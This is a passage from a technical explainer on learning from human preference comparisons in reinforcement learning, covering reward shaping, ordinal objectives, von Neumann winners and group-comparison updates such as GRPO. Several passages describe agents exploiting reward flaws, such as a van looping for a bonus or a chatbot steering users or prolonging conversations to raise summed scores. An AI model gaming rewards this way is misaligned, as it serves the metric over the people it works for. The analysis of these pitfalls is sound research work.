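If a suitable reward does exist, many others usually lead to the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and colleagues described an important family of them in 1999, known as potential shaping. The designer picks any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with 0 for states that end the episode, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

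The agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it, after discounting. Along a full trajectory, these gains and losses cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every return from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

Take a van with three states: a depot, a hub and a customer, where the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9. The designer sets $\Phi$ to 10 at the hub and 0 elsewhere:

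| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to hub | 0 | 9 |
| Hub to customer | 10 | 0 |
| Hub back to depot | 0 | −10 |
| Depot straight to customer | 4 | 4 |

Going through the hub is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original rewards and 9 + 0 = 9 under the shaped ones. The direct route is worth 4 under both. But an engineer who reads the rewards as a description of what the person likes could conclude from the original ones that she doesn't care about reaching the hub, and from the shaped ones that she cares about little else.

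If the designer added a bonus of 9 for reaching the hub but no penalty for going back, the van could collect the bonus repeatedly by driving back and forth. This would be worth about 47, compared with 18 for collecting the bonus once and then delivering.

As Skalse and colleagues showed, even noisy comparisons of full trajectories don't determine how a return is divided among the steps, so we can't use them to distinguish these two sets of rewards. Comparisons of shorter segments are sometimes enough. If the person judges a segment only by its rewards, she prefers the direct delivery over the drive to the hub under the original rewards (4 versus 0), but prefers the drive under the shaped ones (4 versus 9). Bowling and colleagues can likewise prove that their reward is unique up to a positive scale factor because they assume that the person has preferences over histories of every finite length,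 including those that stop at the hub.

### The missing zero point

We have seen that adding the same constant to every reward can lead an agent to prolong an episode. It can even lead the agent to avoid its goal. Suppose a van is three moves from its destination, each move has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. The shortest route has a return of −3, and a five-move detour has a return of −5. If we add 2 to every reward, each move earns 1, so the shortest route has a return of 3 and the detour has a return of 5. A van that never arrives collects reward without limit, so the best policy is now to stay away from the destination.

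Comparisons of segments of equal length cannot reveal this problem, because the constant cancels. Knox and colleagues report that, unless they corrected for it, the summed-reward model performed catastrophically in their experiments on grid worlds where episodes can end.

Christiano and colleagues shifted their predicted rewards to have an average of zero. This sets the constant by convention, not from anything in the person's answers. They avoided the danger by removing episodes of variable length. In the original robotics tasks, for example, an episode ended when the robot fell over. They replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, and in the Atari games they hid the ends of episodes from the agent. They said they did this because an early ending reveals information about the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed-length episodes became common partly because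 the missing constant does no harm in them.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) uses another remedy, which works when episodes have to end at different times. It lets segments continue after an episode ends. Once the van has arrived, it stays at the destination, and every further step has a reward of 0. If the van arrives on the first move of a three-step segment, the segment has one real move and two empty steps. Adding a constant of 2 to the reward for each real move raises this segment's score by 2, but raises the score of a segment with three real moves by 6. The constant no longer cancels, so the answers contain information about it.

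### Segments that are too short

One-step segments don't reveal the discount factor either, because the first step isn't discounted. A designer who has only one-step data has to get the factor from somewhere else. Whether an agent should take B at once or wait for A can depend on it. Two-step segments can reveal the factor if the person discounts later rewards when she compares them. On the (5, 2, 0) scale, the score of B then C minus that of C then A is $2 - 5\gamma$. With Bradley-Terry noise, she would choose B then C 62% of the time if $\gamma$ is 0.3, but only 8% of the time if it is 0.9. Christiano and colleagues didn't discount within their clips, which amounts to assuming that people don't care when something happens within a second or two, but they note that one could also infer the discount factor from the answers.

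Longer segments can still be too short to show which of two routes is better, as in Knox and colleagues' example of a direct exit and a detour. Suppose the direct exit has a penalty of 6 and each of the detour's three moves has a penalty of c. The detour is better if c is less than 2. But a person who never makes a mistake ranks all two-step segments in the same order for any c between 0 and 3, because two moves of the detour then have a smaller total penalty than the direct exit. The person therefore gives the same rankings when c is 1, where the detour is optimal, as when c is 2.5, where the direct exit is optimal.

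A designer who knows the environment can avoid this by using segments long enough to contain both routes from start to finish. Noisy answers would also help if their frequencies depend on the differences in cost. Without either, the learning algorithm, not the person, determines the choice between 1 and 2.5.

### When the learned numbers are advantages

So far we have assumed that the person judges segments by their summed rewards. The delivery experiment suggested that regret fits people's answers better. A segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its optimal advantages. Knox and colleagues (2023) ask what happens if people judge by regret but the engineer still fits a sum of rewards.

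Both models add up one number per step and put the total into the same logistic function, so fitting works the same way whatever the numbers stand for. If the answers come from regret, the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which the engineer then uses as a reward.

This mistake would be harmless if the network had learned the exact advantage. In each state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage. The highest possible return from any state is therefore 0, and the agent achieves it by always taking the best action. For the van, the advantages are 0 for driving to the hub and −5 for the direct route, then, at the hub, 0 for going on to the customer and −1.9 for turning back. An agent that treats these advantages as rewards still delivers through the hub, whatever the discount factor.

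These advantages are a shaped version of the original rewards, with $\Phi(s)$ equal to the best achievable return from state $s$. This shaping makes learning easier because the agent can tell from the immediate reward whether an action was a mistake. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated tasks with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience. It learned faster from advantages inferred from 100,000 synthetic preferences than from the true rewards. The researchers suggest this may explain why the summed-reward model works well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

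Problems arise when the estimates are wrong, and the most obvious error is again an added constant. If the network adds 2 to all four of the van's advantages, it fits the comparisons of equal-length segments just as well. But driving to the hub now earns 2 and turning back earns 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving back and forth for ever is worth 11, while delivering the parcel is worth 3.8.

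Without discounting, whether the agent finishes a task depends on the total reward around each loop, meaning a segment that starts and ends in the same state. If some loop has a positive total, the agent can repeat it and never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish, even in a task where it should carry on. Knox and colleagues used this to predict when treating estimated advantages as rewards would do better or worse than taking the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two methods differed in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and the prediction was right in 73 of those 75. All the preferences in these tests were synthetic and came from the regret model, so the tests don't show whether people judge by regret.

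The simplest remedy is to skip the second stage of training and choose the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state. Adding a constant to all the estimates doesn't change that choice. But this relies on people judging by regret. If the van's numbers were ordinary rewards, the same rule would choose the direct route at the depot, because 4 is more than 0.

An engineer could instead subtract the same number from every action's score in a state, chosen so that the best action scores 0. In 90 small grid worlds, an agent trained on these corrected scores behaved just like one that picked the action with the highest advantage. Knox and colleagues don't recommend this correction, since it can change the optimal policy if people actually judged by summed reward. They prefer to include the empty steps after an episode ends, which doesn't commit the engineer to either model. In their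 tests, this moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

The same question arises for chatbots. Engineers often collect comparisons of single replies and train the model to maximise each reply's score separately, even though a conversation may have many turns. The training code is the same whether the scores are rewards or advantages. If they are rewards, this method ignores everything that happens after the reply, but if they are advantages, they already include the reply's expected effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct.

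The difference matters if an engineer adds up the scores over a conversation. When people only compare replies to the same prompt, each prompt's scores include an undetermined constant. A model trained to maximise the total could then increase it by steering the user towards prompts with large constants, or by prolonging the conversation, even if neither makes its replies better.

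## Choosing an objective that needs only ranks

Inferring rewards from comparisons requires assumptions about people's mistakes and about how value adds up over a trajectory. A designer can avoid many of these assumptions by replacing the expected return with an objective that depends only on the order of the outcomes, such as the median outcome. An order-preserving transformation of the outcomes' values then never changes the agent's choices.

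An objective that needs only ranks doesn't add information to the ranking. The order of A, B and C still doesn't determine whether getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C. The objective settles such questions by a fixed rule, and the designer has to judge whether that rule suits the task.

### Quantiles

If we line up a policy's possible outcomes from worst to best, giving each one space in proportion to its probability, the median is the outcome in the middle and the other quantiles are on either side of it. An agent that maximises the 0.05-quantile maximises the result it reaches or exceeds 95% of the time. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and Weng, 2016) mentions that Amazon optimises a 99.9% quantile for its cloud services because it wants nearly all customers to be satisfied, not just the average one.

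When outcomes have only a few grades, the $\tau$-quantile has two versions. The lower one is the lowest grade $g$ for which the chance of $g$ or worse is at least $\tau$. The upper one is the highest grade $g$ for which the chance of $g$ or better is at least $1-\tau$. They are usually the same, but for an even chance of A or C, the lower median is C and the upper median is A. A cautious designer would use the lower one.

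Weng applies quantiles to MDPs with ordinal rewards, where each step yields a grade instead of a number. He starts from the same discounted counts of each grade that he uses to test for dominance. In a task that never ends, these counts add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so dividing by this total gives a distribution over grades. In his two-state problem, the total is 2. Always taking $b$ puts 80% of the distribution on the big reward and 20% on nothing, while always taking $a$ puts all of it on the small reward. So $b$ has the higher median (big against small), but $a$ has the higher 0.1-quantile (small against nothing).

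To find the best policy, Weng uses linear programming. The unknowns $x(s,a)$ are the expected discounted numbers of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. They have to satisfy

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\,x(s',a),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. This says that the agent can only act in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. The method for the lower quantile is:

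1. Start with the worst grade, and find the policy that yields rewards of this grade or worse as rarely as possible.
2. If their discounted count is below $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, the agent can achieve a higher quantile. Move up one grade and repeat.
3. Stop at the first grade where even the smallest possible count reaches $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. This grade is the best achievable quantile, and the policy from the previous round achieves it.

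For the median in the two-state problem, the threshold is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The smallest possible count is 0 for "nothing", 0.4 for "small or worse" and 2 for "big or worse". The search stops at "big", and the previous round's policy always takes $b$.

Quantiles can make an agent's plans inconsistent over time. Suppose a fast supplier delivers the same day 52% of the time and otherwise loses the parcel, while a slow one delivers a day late 62% of the time and otherwise loses it. The medians are A and B, so the agent picks the fast supplier. But suppose it has to plan a step earlier, when there is an even chance that neither will be available. It would then have to use a third supplier, which delivers a day late 40% of the time and loses the rest. The complete plans look like this:

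| Plan | A | B | C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast supplier if available | 26% | 20% | 54% | C |
| Slow supplier if available | 0% | 51% | 49% | B |

The agent now plans to use the slow supplier, although it would prefer the fast one once it learned that both were available. The Bellman equation can't produce this plan, because it assumes that the best plan for a whole task contains the best plan for each later part. (The percentages come from an example by Weng.)

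Gilbert and Weng address this by having the agent choose a plan at the start and keep to it, because an agent that chooses afresh at each step may end up following a plan that is worse than another available one by every standard. Their learning algorithm, a variant of Q-learning, ranks the final states of episodes and maximises a quantile of them.

A quantile is also coarse, so many policies may tie. Weng suggests breaking ties by maximising the share of rewards above the quantile. He also warns against using the most frequent grade as the objective, though it also depends only on ranks. One supplier might deliver 60% of parcels a day late and lose 40%. Another might deliver 31% the same day and 30% a day late, and lose 39%. The most frequent result is a late delivery for the first supplier and a lost parcel for the second, so this objective would favour the first even though the second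 dominates it.

### Dominance between policies

Stochastic dominance doesn't have these problems, but it often gives no verdict.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tried this approach on the simulated cancer treatment in which another study had given death a reward of −60. They replaced the numbers with a partial ranking of six-month treatments. A treatment that the patient survives ranks above one that ends in death. When the patient survives both treatments, one is at least as good as the other if its highest toxicity and final tumour size are both no greater. All other pairs are incomparable, including pairs in which both treatments end in death.

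They then gave 200 simulated patients one of four constant doses. Higher doses shrank the tumour but were more toxic, so none of the four was better than another on both measures. To get more comparisons for training a policy, the researchers simulated ten pairs of treatments for each pair of doses in a given state and counted which dose won more often, using a statistical test to ignore small differences. The trained policy did not beat the constant doses on both measures either. But no random mixture of the constant doses beat it, and its patients had the lowest death rate of any policy tested.

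The training rule therefore no longer required strict dominance, so a dose could win by being better most of the time, even if it sometimes did worse.

### The chance of beating another action

Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, build a whole learning algorithm on the idea of winning more often. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with one number for each action in each state. Their version keeps a list $D(s,a)$ with one entry per grade, which estimates how often the agent will receive each grade after taking that action. When the agent receives grade $i$ and moves to state $s'$, it updates the list by

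$$D(s,a) \leftarrow D(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[e_i + \gamma\,D(s',a^*) - D(s,a)\big].$$

Here $e_i$ is a list with 1 for grade $i$ and 0 for the others, $a^*$ is the action the agent currently considers best in $s'$, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. This is the usual Q-learning update with a list in place of a number. Dividing each list by its total turns it into probabilities $p_i(s,a)$, and the chance that action $a$ beats action $a'$ is

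$$P(a \succ a') = \sum_i p_i(s,a)\Big(\sum_{j<i} p_j(s,a') + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_i(s,a')\Big).$$

A tie counts as half a win. For example, if A is the best outcome and C the worst, a supplier with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C wins 60.5% of comparisons against a supplier with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The agent picks the action with the highest average chance of beating the others. In larger tasks, a separate neural network for each action predicts these outcome probabilities.

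Zap and colleagues tested the method on two standard control tasks. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Acrobot it swings up an arm with two links. They compared it with ordinary learning on the original rewards and on altered rewards with the same order. The results are averages over five or ten runs:

| Test | Ordinal | Original rewards | Altered rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
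| CartPole, networks, score after 160 episodes (maximum 200) | About 150 | About 150 | Below 100 |
| Acrobot, networks, success rate after 1,000 episodes | Nearly 100% | Similar | 60% |
| Acrobot, tables, success rate after 10,000 episodes | About 30% | Similar | Clearly lower |

The ordinal method learned CartPole faster than ordinary learning, but it was slower on Acrobot with only a few hundred episodes. After 1,000 episodes of CartPole, all three methods that used networks did about equally well. The ordinal method took about twice as much computing time in some settings and hardly any more in others.

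These results show that the method can learn without carefully designed rewards, but they are a weak test of the difference between ordinal and cardinal information. The researchers altered the rewards by subtracting the lowest reward from each and dividing by 100, a positive affine transformation that keeps the relative sizes of the gaps the same. The change probably harmed learning because adding a constant to every reward matters when episodes can end at different times, and perhaps because very small rewards slow a network's learning. A stronger test would use tasks where two reward scales with the same order but different gaps require different behaviour.

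Dividing each list by its total also discards the number of rewards, so one good step and one bad step give the same probabilities as ten of each. This doesn't matter in Weng's endless tasks, where the total is always the same, but it can matter when episodes differ in length.

### Beating a fixed opponent

The agent can instead compare its outcomes with those of a fixed opponent, such as a customer's current delivery company. Let $w(x)$ be the chance that outcome $x$ beats one drawn from the opponent's record, again counting a tie as half a win. A policy's win rate is the average of $w$ over its outcomes. As Weng points out, $w$ therefore works as a numerical reward, and the agent can maximise it with any standard algorithm.

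The opponent's record determines the scale:

| Opponent's record | $w(A)$ | $w(B)$ | $w(C)$ | Equivalent scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one third of the time, C two thirds | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | (3, 2, 0) |
| A 60% of the time, C 40% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | (5, 2, 0) |
| A, B and C equally often | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | (2, 1, 0) |

So choosing an opponent means choosing utilities, but the choice can be easier to justify. A designer can explain why she chose the present delivery company as the standard, while she may have no reason for choosing (5, 2, 0). If there is no natural opponent, her choice of opponent is arbitrary too.

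### Cycles and the von Neumann winner

Without a natural opponent, one could look for a policy that beats every other policy more than half the time. There may be no such policy, even if a person has a perfectly consistent ranking of all the outcomes. Suppose there are nine outcomes, numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and three lotteries that each give one of three outcomes with equal probability:

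- {2, 4, 9} beats {1, 6, 8} in five of the nine possible pairings. The 2 and the 4 each beat the 1, and the 9 beats everything.
- {1, 6, 8} beats {3, 5, 7} in five of nine. The 6 beats the 3 and the 5, and the 8 beats everything.
- {3, 5, 7} beats {2, 4, 9} in five of nine. The 3 beats the 2, and the 5 and the 7 each beat both the 2 and the 4.

Each lottery beats the next, and the last beats the first. No utility function for the nine outcomes can reproduce this cycle. An agent that always paid a little to switch to the lottery with the higher win rate would be a money pump.

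Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, propose a solution that they call the von Neumann winner. It is a random mixture of options that wins at least half the time against every option. To define it, let $M(a,b)$ be the chance that $a$ beats $b$ minus the chance that $b$ beats $a$. The mixture picks option $a$ with probability $w_a$, and these probabilities must satisfy

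$$\sum_a w_a\,M(a,b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every option } b.$$

In the example, the winner picks each lottery one third of the time. Against {2, 4, 9}, the three lotteries win 1/2, 4/9 and 5/9 of the time, which averages exactly one half. The same is true against the other two lotteries. Always picking the same lottery can't match this, because each one loses to another.

A von Neumann winner always exists. The proof uses a game in which two players each choose a mixture, and each gains whatever the other loses. John von Neumann proved that in any such game with finitely many options, the most one player can guarantee herself equals the smallest gain the other can limit her to. Here both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee a positive gain, and this common value must be zero. Some mixture therefore guarantees at least zero against every opponent, as the definition requires.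 If a single option beats all the others, it is the only von Neumann winner.

Duplicating an option can change the result if we average each option's win rate over all other options, as Zap and colleagues do. Each of the three lotteries in the cycle averages 50%. Adding a second copy of {1, 6, 8} raises the average for {2, 4, 9} to 51.9%, putting it first even though the outcomes haven't changed. The von Neumann winner only has to split the weight of {1, 6, 8} between the two copies. Dudík and colleagues consider this important because a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically.

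When the best action depends on the situation, one approach treats whole policies as the options. The table of all pairs of policies is then far too large to write down, so practical algorithms approximate the von Neumann winner. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) targets a regularised version of that winner.

The von Neumann winner still does not depend on how much better one outcome is than another. A gamble with a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C beats a guaranteed B 51% of the time, so if these are the only options, the von Neumann winner always picks the gamble. On the (3, 2, 0) scale, the gamble is worth 1.53 and B is worth 2.

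### When a best policy exists

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) studies which rankings of policies allow a best policy. It uses a model called a Direct Preference Process, which has finite sets of observations and actions, a fixed number of steps, and an environment that may depend on the full history. In place of a reward function, the model has a ranking of lotteries over full trajectories. A policy is optimal if, from every point the agent can reach, no other policy leads to a better lottery.

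Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists if the ranking is complete, transitive and consistent, even if it isn't continuous. Consistency means that if one lottery is at least as good as another, mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, keeps it at least as good. This is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, because mixing may turn a strict preference into indifference.

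The proof works backwards from the end:

1. At the last decision, the agent picks the action that leads to the best lottery. One exists because the ranking is complete and transitive and there are finitely many actions.
2. One step earlier, each action leads to a mixture of the lotteries that can follow. By consistency, using the best choice from step 1 in each case can't make the mixture worse.
3. The agent therefore picks the best action at this step too, and the argument repeats until it reaches the start.

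The Bellman equation is a special case of this procedure. Most of the other objectives in this section fail one of the three conditions. Medians give a complete and transitive ranking, but the example with the fast and slow suppliers shows that this ranking isn't consistent. Direct win rates between lotteries can be cyclic, and dominance leaves some pairs unranked. The win rate against a fixed opponent meets all three because it is an expected utility.

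Some rankings meet the conditions although no reward function expresses them. In one of the paper's examples, the agent prefers any lottery with no chance of a certain unacceptable event to any lottery with some chance of it. It ranks the safe lotteries by expected utility and the risky ones only by how likely the event is. In another example, the agent compares lotteries by one expected utility and uses a second only to break ties. Both rankings violate continuity. In the first, for instance, a better prize can't make up for even a tiny chance of the unacceptable event.

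The second example suggests an objective that needs only the ranking of outcomes. For the parcels, the agent first minimises the chance of C and then, among policies that tie, maximises the chance of A. This rule is complete, transitive and consistent, so it always has an optimal policy in this setting.

Although no reward function expresses the ranking, in practice a large enough penalty for C leads to the same best behaviour as the ranking in a known environment with finitely many trajectories. No single penalty works in every environment, because the penalty has to be larger when policies differ less in risk.

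The theorem also assumes that someone can supply a complete ranking of lotteries, which requires far more information than a ranking of states, and that the agent can remember everything. An agent that can't tell some situations apart can behave optimally only if the same action is best in all of them.

### Rare disasters and very large gains

The main objection to these objectives is that they don't account for how bad a rare disaster is or how good a very large gain is. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients, leaves 30% unchanged and kills 10%. Another cures 40%, leaves 60% unchanged and kills nobody. The first has a 57% win rate against the second, counting ties as half a win, and also has the better median. Zap and colleagues developed their method partly because they worried that numerical rewards let several cures make up for a death, but cures can also make up for deaths under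 their win rate. They note that a designer could separately make the agent avoid the lowest grade.

Defenders can reply that a ranking doesn't show how bad the worst outcome is. If we replaced death with a mild headache, the ranking of the three outcomes would be the same, but most people would then choose the first treatment. Any objective that uses only the ranking and the probabilities has to treat the two cases alike. This is correct, but it doesn't make the first treatment a good choice when the worst outcome is death. It is a reason to collect more information when the worst outcome might be a disaster.

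Nor are these objectives neutral about the missing information. Each has its own answer to how large the chance of A must be before the agent gives up a certain B for a gamble between A and C:

| Objective | The agent gambles if the chance of A is |
|---|---|
| Median | Above 50% |
| Lower 0.1-quantile | Above 90% |
| Direct win rate, or von Neumann winner | Above 50% |
| Win rate against an opponent with A one third of the time and C two thirds | Above 67% |
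| Minimise C first, then maximise A | 100% |
| Stochastic dominance | No verdict unless the chance is 0% or 100% |

For an agent that maximises expected utility, this threshold is $p$, B's position between C and A, so a designer who picks the median treats this choice as if $p$ were one half. She may prefer to set a threshold directly as a probability, especially if she wants a guarantee such as "at least 95% of parcels arrive". Quantiles also protect her from a badly chosen extreme number, because scoring death at −60 or −6,000 gives the same result. But if the doctor knows that a death is far worse than a failed treatment, the designer has to ask how much risk of death a cure is worth, or set a limit on that risk before the agent maximises anything else.

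## Updating a policy from comparisons alone

A designer who has settled on win rates still needs a way to raise them. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) distinguish three ways to get from comparisons to a policy. A system can infer a utility function and maximise it, or learn to predict which of two options the person prefers. It can also adjust the policy directly so that preferred behaviour becomes more likely, which is the only one of the three methods that doesn't build a model of what the person wants.

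Some methods that start from ordinal preferences still train on a reward. *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards* (Ju, Hei and colleagues, 2024) is inspired by ordinal utility theory, but its method converts comparisons of trajectories into Elo ratings, the scores that chess federations give players, and uses those ratings as rewards. Elo ratings assume the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model, so the earlier questions about that curve also apply here.

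### The group update

The simplest direct method repeats four steps:

1. The agent makes several attempts at the same task from the same starting point.
2. A judge, who may be a person or a language model, compares the attempts in pairs.
3. Each attempt scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Its average score serves as its advantage.
4. The algorithm makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

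If $c_{ij}$ is the result of attempt $i$ against attempt $j$, and there are $K$ attempts, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}.$$

Suppose four attempts have returns of 10, 3, 2 and −5. The judge ranks them correctly, and the algorithm receives only the comparison results. The best attempt wins all three of its comparisons, so its advantage is 1. The next wins two and loses one, which gives 1/3, and the other two get −1/3 and −1. If the best return were 1,000 instead of 10, that attempt would still win three comparisons, so all four advantages would stay the same.

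Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, uses the numbers themselves. It subtracts the group's average return from each return and divides by the group's standard deviation:

| Return of the attempt | Advantage from comparisons | GRPO, best return 10 | GRPO, best return 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 1,000 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.09 | −0.57 |
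| 2 | −1/3 | −0.09 | −0.57 |
| −5 | −1 | −1.41 | −0.59 |

When the best return is 1,000, GRPO treats the other three attempts as almost equally bad. This is sensible if the 1,000 is accurate, but not if it comes from an error in a reward model.

Each attempt is compared with other attempts from the agent's current policy, so its advantage is, on average, its chance of beating a new attempt from that policy minus its chance of losing to one. The last section showed that a win rate against a fixed opponent works as a numerical reward. Here the opponent changes with every update, so the reward does too.

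### Win rates and tournaments in practice

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use updates of this type because reward models often give similar attempts nearly the same score. Suppose four images score 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the best and worst have advantages of 1.41 and −1.41, the same as if the scores were −5, 2.5, 2.5 and 10. The agent therefore learns from small differences in score even when they are only noise.

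In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that an image generator trained on such scores drifted towards oversaturated or unnaturally dark pictures while its scores kept rising. They instead generated eight images per prompt, compared every pair, and standardised each image's win rate within the group. The resulting generator scored 69.5 on their own benchmark of how well images follow prompts, against 63.6 for the best score-based training and 61.3 before training. Their method also led on an older benchmark, by 51.9 to 50.2.

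The method doesn't use scores, but it still needs a model of what people like, because the comparisons came from a learned preference model. That model was different from the ones that supplied the scores, so part of the gain may come from using a better preference model.

Win rates also don't stop small differences from producing large updates. If a judge ranks four attempts consistently and without ties, their advantages are always 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1, however similar the attempts are. Comparisons help only if the judge orders similar attempts more reliably when it sees them side by side.

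Comparing every pair of attempts takes a lot of computation in larger groups, since even eight attempts make 28 pairs. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests several tournament formats for training an agent that plans trips. The preferred format starts with one attempt in which the language model always picks its most probable next word. The judge compares the seven other attempts with this one, and the resulting rough ranking seeds a knockout tournament. The top seed meets the bottom seed, so two good attempts are unlikely to meet early. The final order determines each attempt's advantage.

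Zhang and colleagues measured how often judges preferred the trained agent's plans to reference plans from strong commercial models:

| Format for groups of eight | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| Each attempt against one reference attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Knockout with seeds | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

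The seeded knockout did nearly as well as comparing every pair, with half the comparisons. In the paper's main results, the same method reaches 41.8%, against 16.4% for GRPO with scores. The difference between 32.5% and 41.8% is much larger than most of the gaps between formats, so the exact order of the formats means little. The comparison with GRPO isn't quite fair, because the tournament judge saw the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judge that scored attempts for GRPO saw only the final answer.

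Tournament-GRPO, another method from 2026, uses tournaments within groups for long-form writing. Self-play preference optimisation (SPO), which Gokul Swamy and colleagues published in 2024, compares each new trajectory with the agent's own recent ones. The trajectory's average result becomes its score, which the algorithm divides equally among the trajectory's steps. By playing against itself, the agent can approach a von Neumann winner.

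### Comparing what follows each step

All these methods give every action in an attempt the same credit. If an agent plays well for a long time, then makes one mistake and still wins, the mistake gets as much credit as each of the good actions.

Yu (2026) instead proposes comparing what happens after each time step in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*. This is a single-author draft, so others still need to check its theorem and experiments, but it covers the multi-step case in more detail than the papers on groups do.

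At time $t$, the judge compares the trajectories that are still running, considering only what happens from that step on. A judge that makes no mistakes picks the trajectory with the higher reward-to-go $G_t$, the discounted sum of rewards from that step to the end. Each trajectory's average result in these comparisons is then used as the advantage of its action at time $t$.

Suppose an agent makes three trajectories of two parcel orders each, and the person's scale is (5, 2, 0) without discounting:

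| Trajectory | Reward-to-go at step 1 | Advantage at step 1 | Reward-to-go at step 2 | Advantage at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then C | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B then B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
| C then B | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1/2 |

In "A then C", Yu's method gives the order that lost the second parcel an advantage of −1. A method that compares whole trajectories would give it an advantage of 1, because the trajectory won overall.

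Yu's method is unaffected by any order-preserving transformation of the rewards-to-go, but an order-preserving transformation of the reward at each step can affect it. On the (3, 2, 0) scale, for example, "B then B" would win at step 1.

### What the update optimises

Yu's main theorem describes the average update when the judge makes no mistakes and the $K$ trajectories run independently after a shared start. Let $G'_t$ be the reward-to-go of another trajectory that the same policy might produce, and $T'$ the length of that trajectory. The net win rate of a value $x$ at time $t$ is

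$$u_t(x) = P(G'_t < x \mid T' > t) - P(G'_t > x \mid T' > t).$$

If $p_t$ is the chance that a trajectory is still running at time $t$, the chance that at least one opponent is still running is $w_t = 1 - (1 - p_t)^{K-1}$. The expected update is then

$$K \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[ \mathbf{1}\{T > t\}\; w_t\, u_t(G_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{T > t\}$ is 1 while the trajectory is running and 0 afterwards, and $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change to the policy's parameters that makes the action more likely. Ordinary policy-gradient learning has the same form, with $G_t$ in place of $w_t\,u_t(G_t)$. So comparing trajectories replaces each reward-to-go with its win rate and gives less weight to time steps that few trajectories reach.

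The proof fixes one trajectory and one time step. The opponents are independent draws from the same policy, so if at least one is still running, the average result against them has an expected value of $u_t(G_t)$. If none is running, the advantage is 0. The expected advantage is therefore $u_t(G_t)$ multiplied by $w_t$, the probability that at least one opponent is still running. With eight trajectories, each with a 10% chance of still running, $w_t$ is about 0.52.

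To check the formula, Yu calculated the expected update exactly in five small random environments and compared it with the average over 400,000 sampled groups. Every component agreed within about two standard errors. Without $w_t$, the formula was off by 14 to 124 standard errors.

At each time step, the update pushes the policy towards a higher chance of beating an independent trajectory from that point on. These pushes need not add up to the gradient of any single objective, and the theorem doesn't identify a quantity that the whole update increases.

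If the environment is deterministic and the policy has a separate entry for each state and time, Yu can say more:

- If the policy's later choices are also deterministic, the update ranks the actions in a state in the order of their true values.
- If the policy is optimal and a little probability moves to a worse action that the agent could take along its path, the update reduces that action's probability again.
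- If a better action exists along the path of a deterministic policy, and it gets a little probability, the update makes it more likely still.

These results don't guarantee that learning reaches the best policy. If no single change of action would improve the agent's path, the comparisons give it no signal, even if a quite different path would be better. If the agent still acts at random later on, that randomness can also make the update rank actions in the wrong order. In 300 randomly generated deterministic environments with such policies, the update misranked 107 of 5,011 pairs of actions.

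### Small gains and large losses

In a stochastic environment, the update can favour an action with a lower average return. Yu's example has two actions. A safe one always yields 0. A risky one yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, so its mean is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-20) = -1.1.$$

An agent that maximises expected return chooses the safe action. But the risky action beats the safe one 90% of the time and loses to it 10% of the time, a net win rate of 0.8, so the comparison update moves towards the risky action. The update would be the same if the loss were 20,000 instead of 20.

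Yu tested a choice of the same type among five actions, one of which won 90% of comparisons but had a lower mean reward. Learning from comparisons settled on that action in all 20 runs, and so did GRPO, even though it uses the numerical rewards. Suppose a group contains four safe attempts and four risky ones from Yu's example. If all the risky ones succeed, GRPO gives them a total advantage of 4. If one of them loses 20, their total is only −1.3, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which the loss makes much larger.

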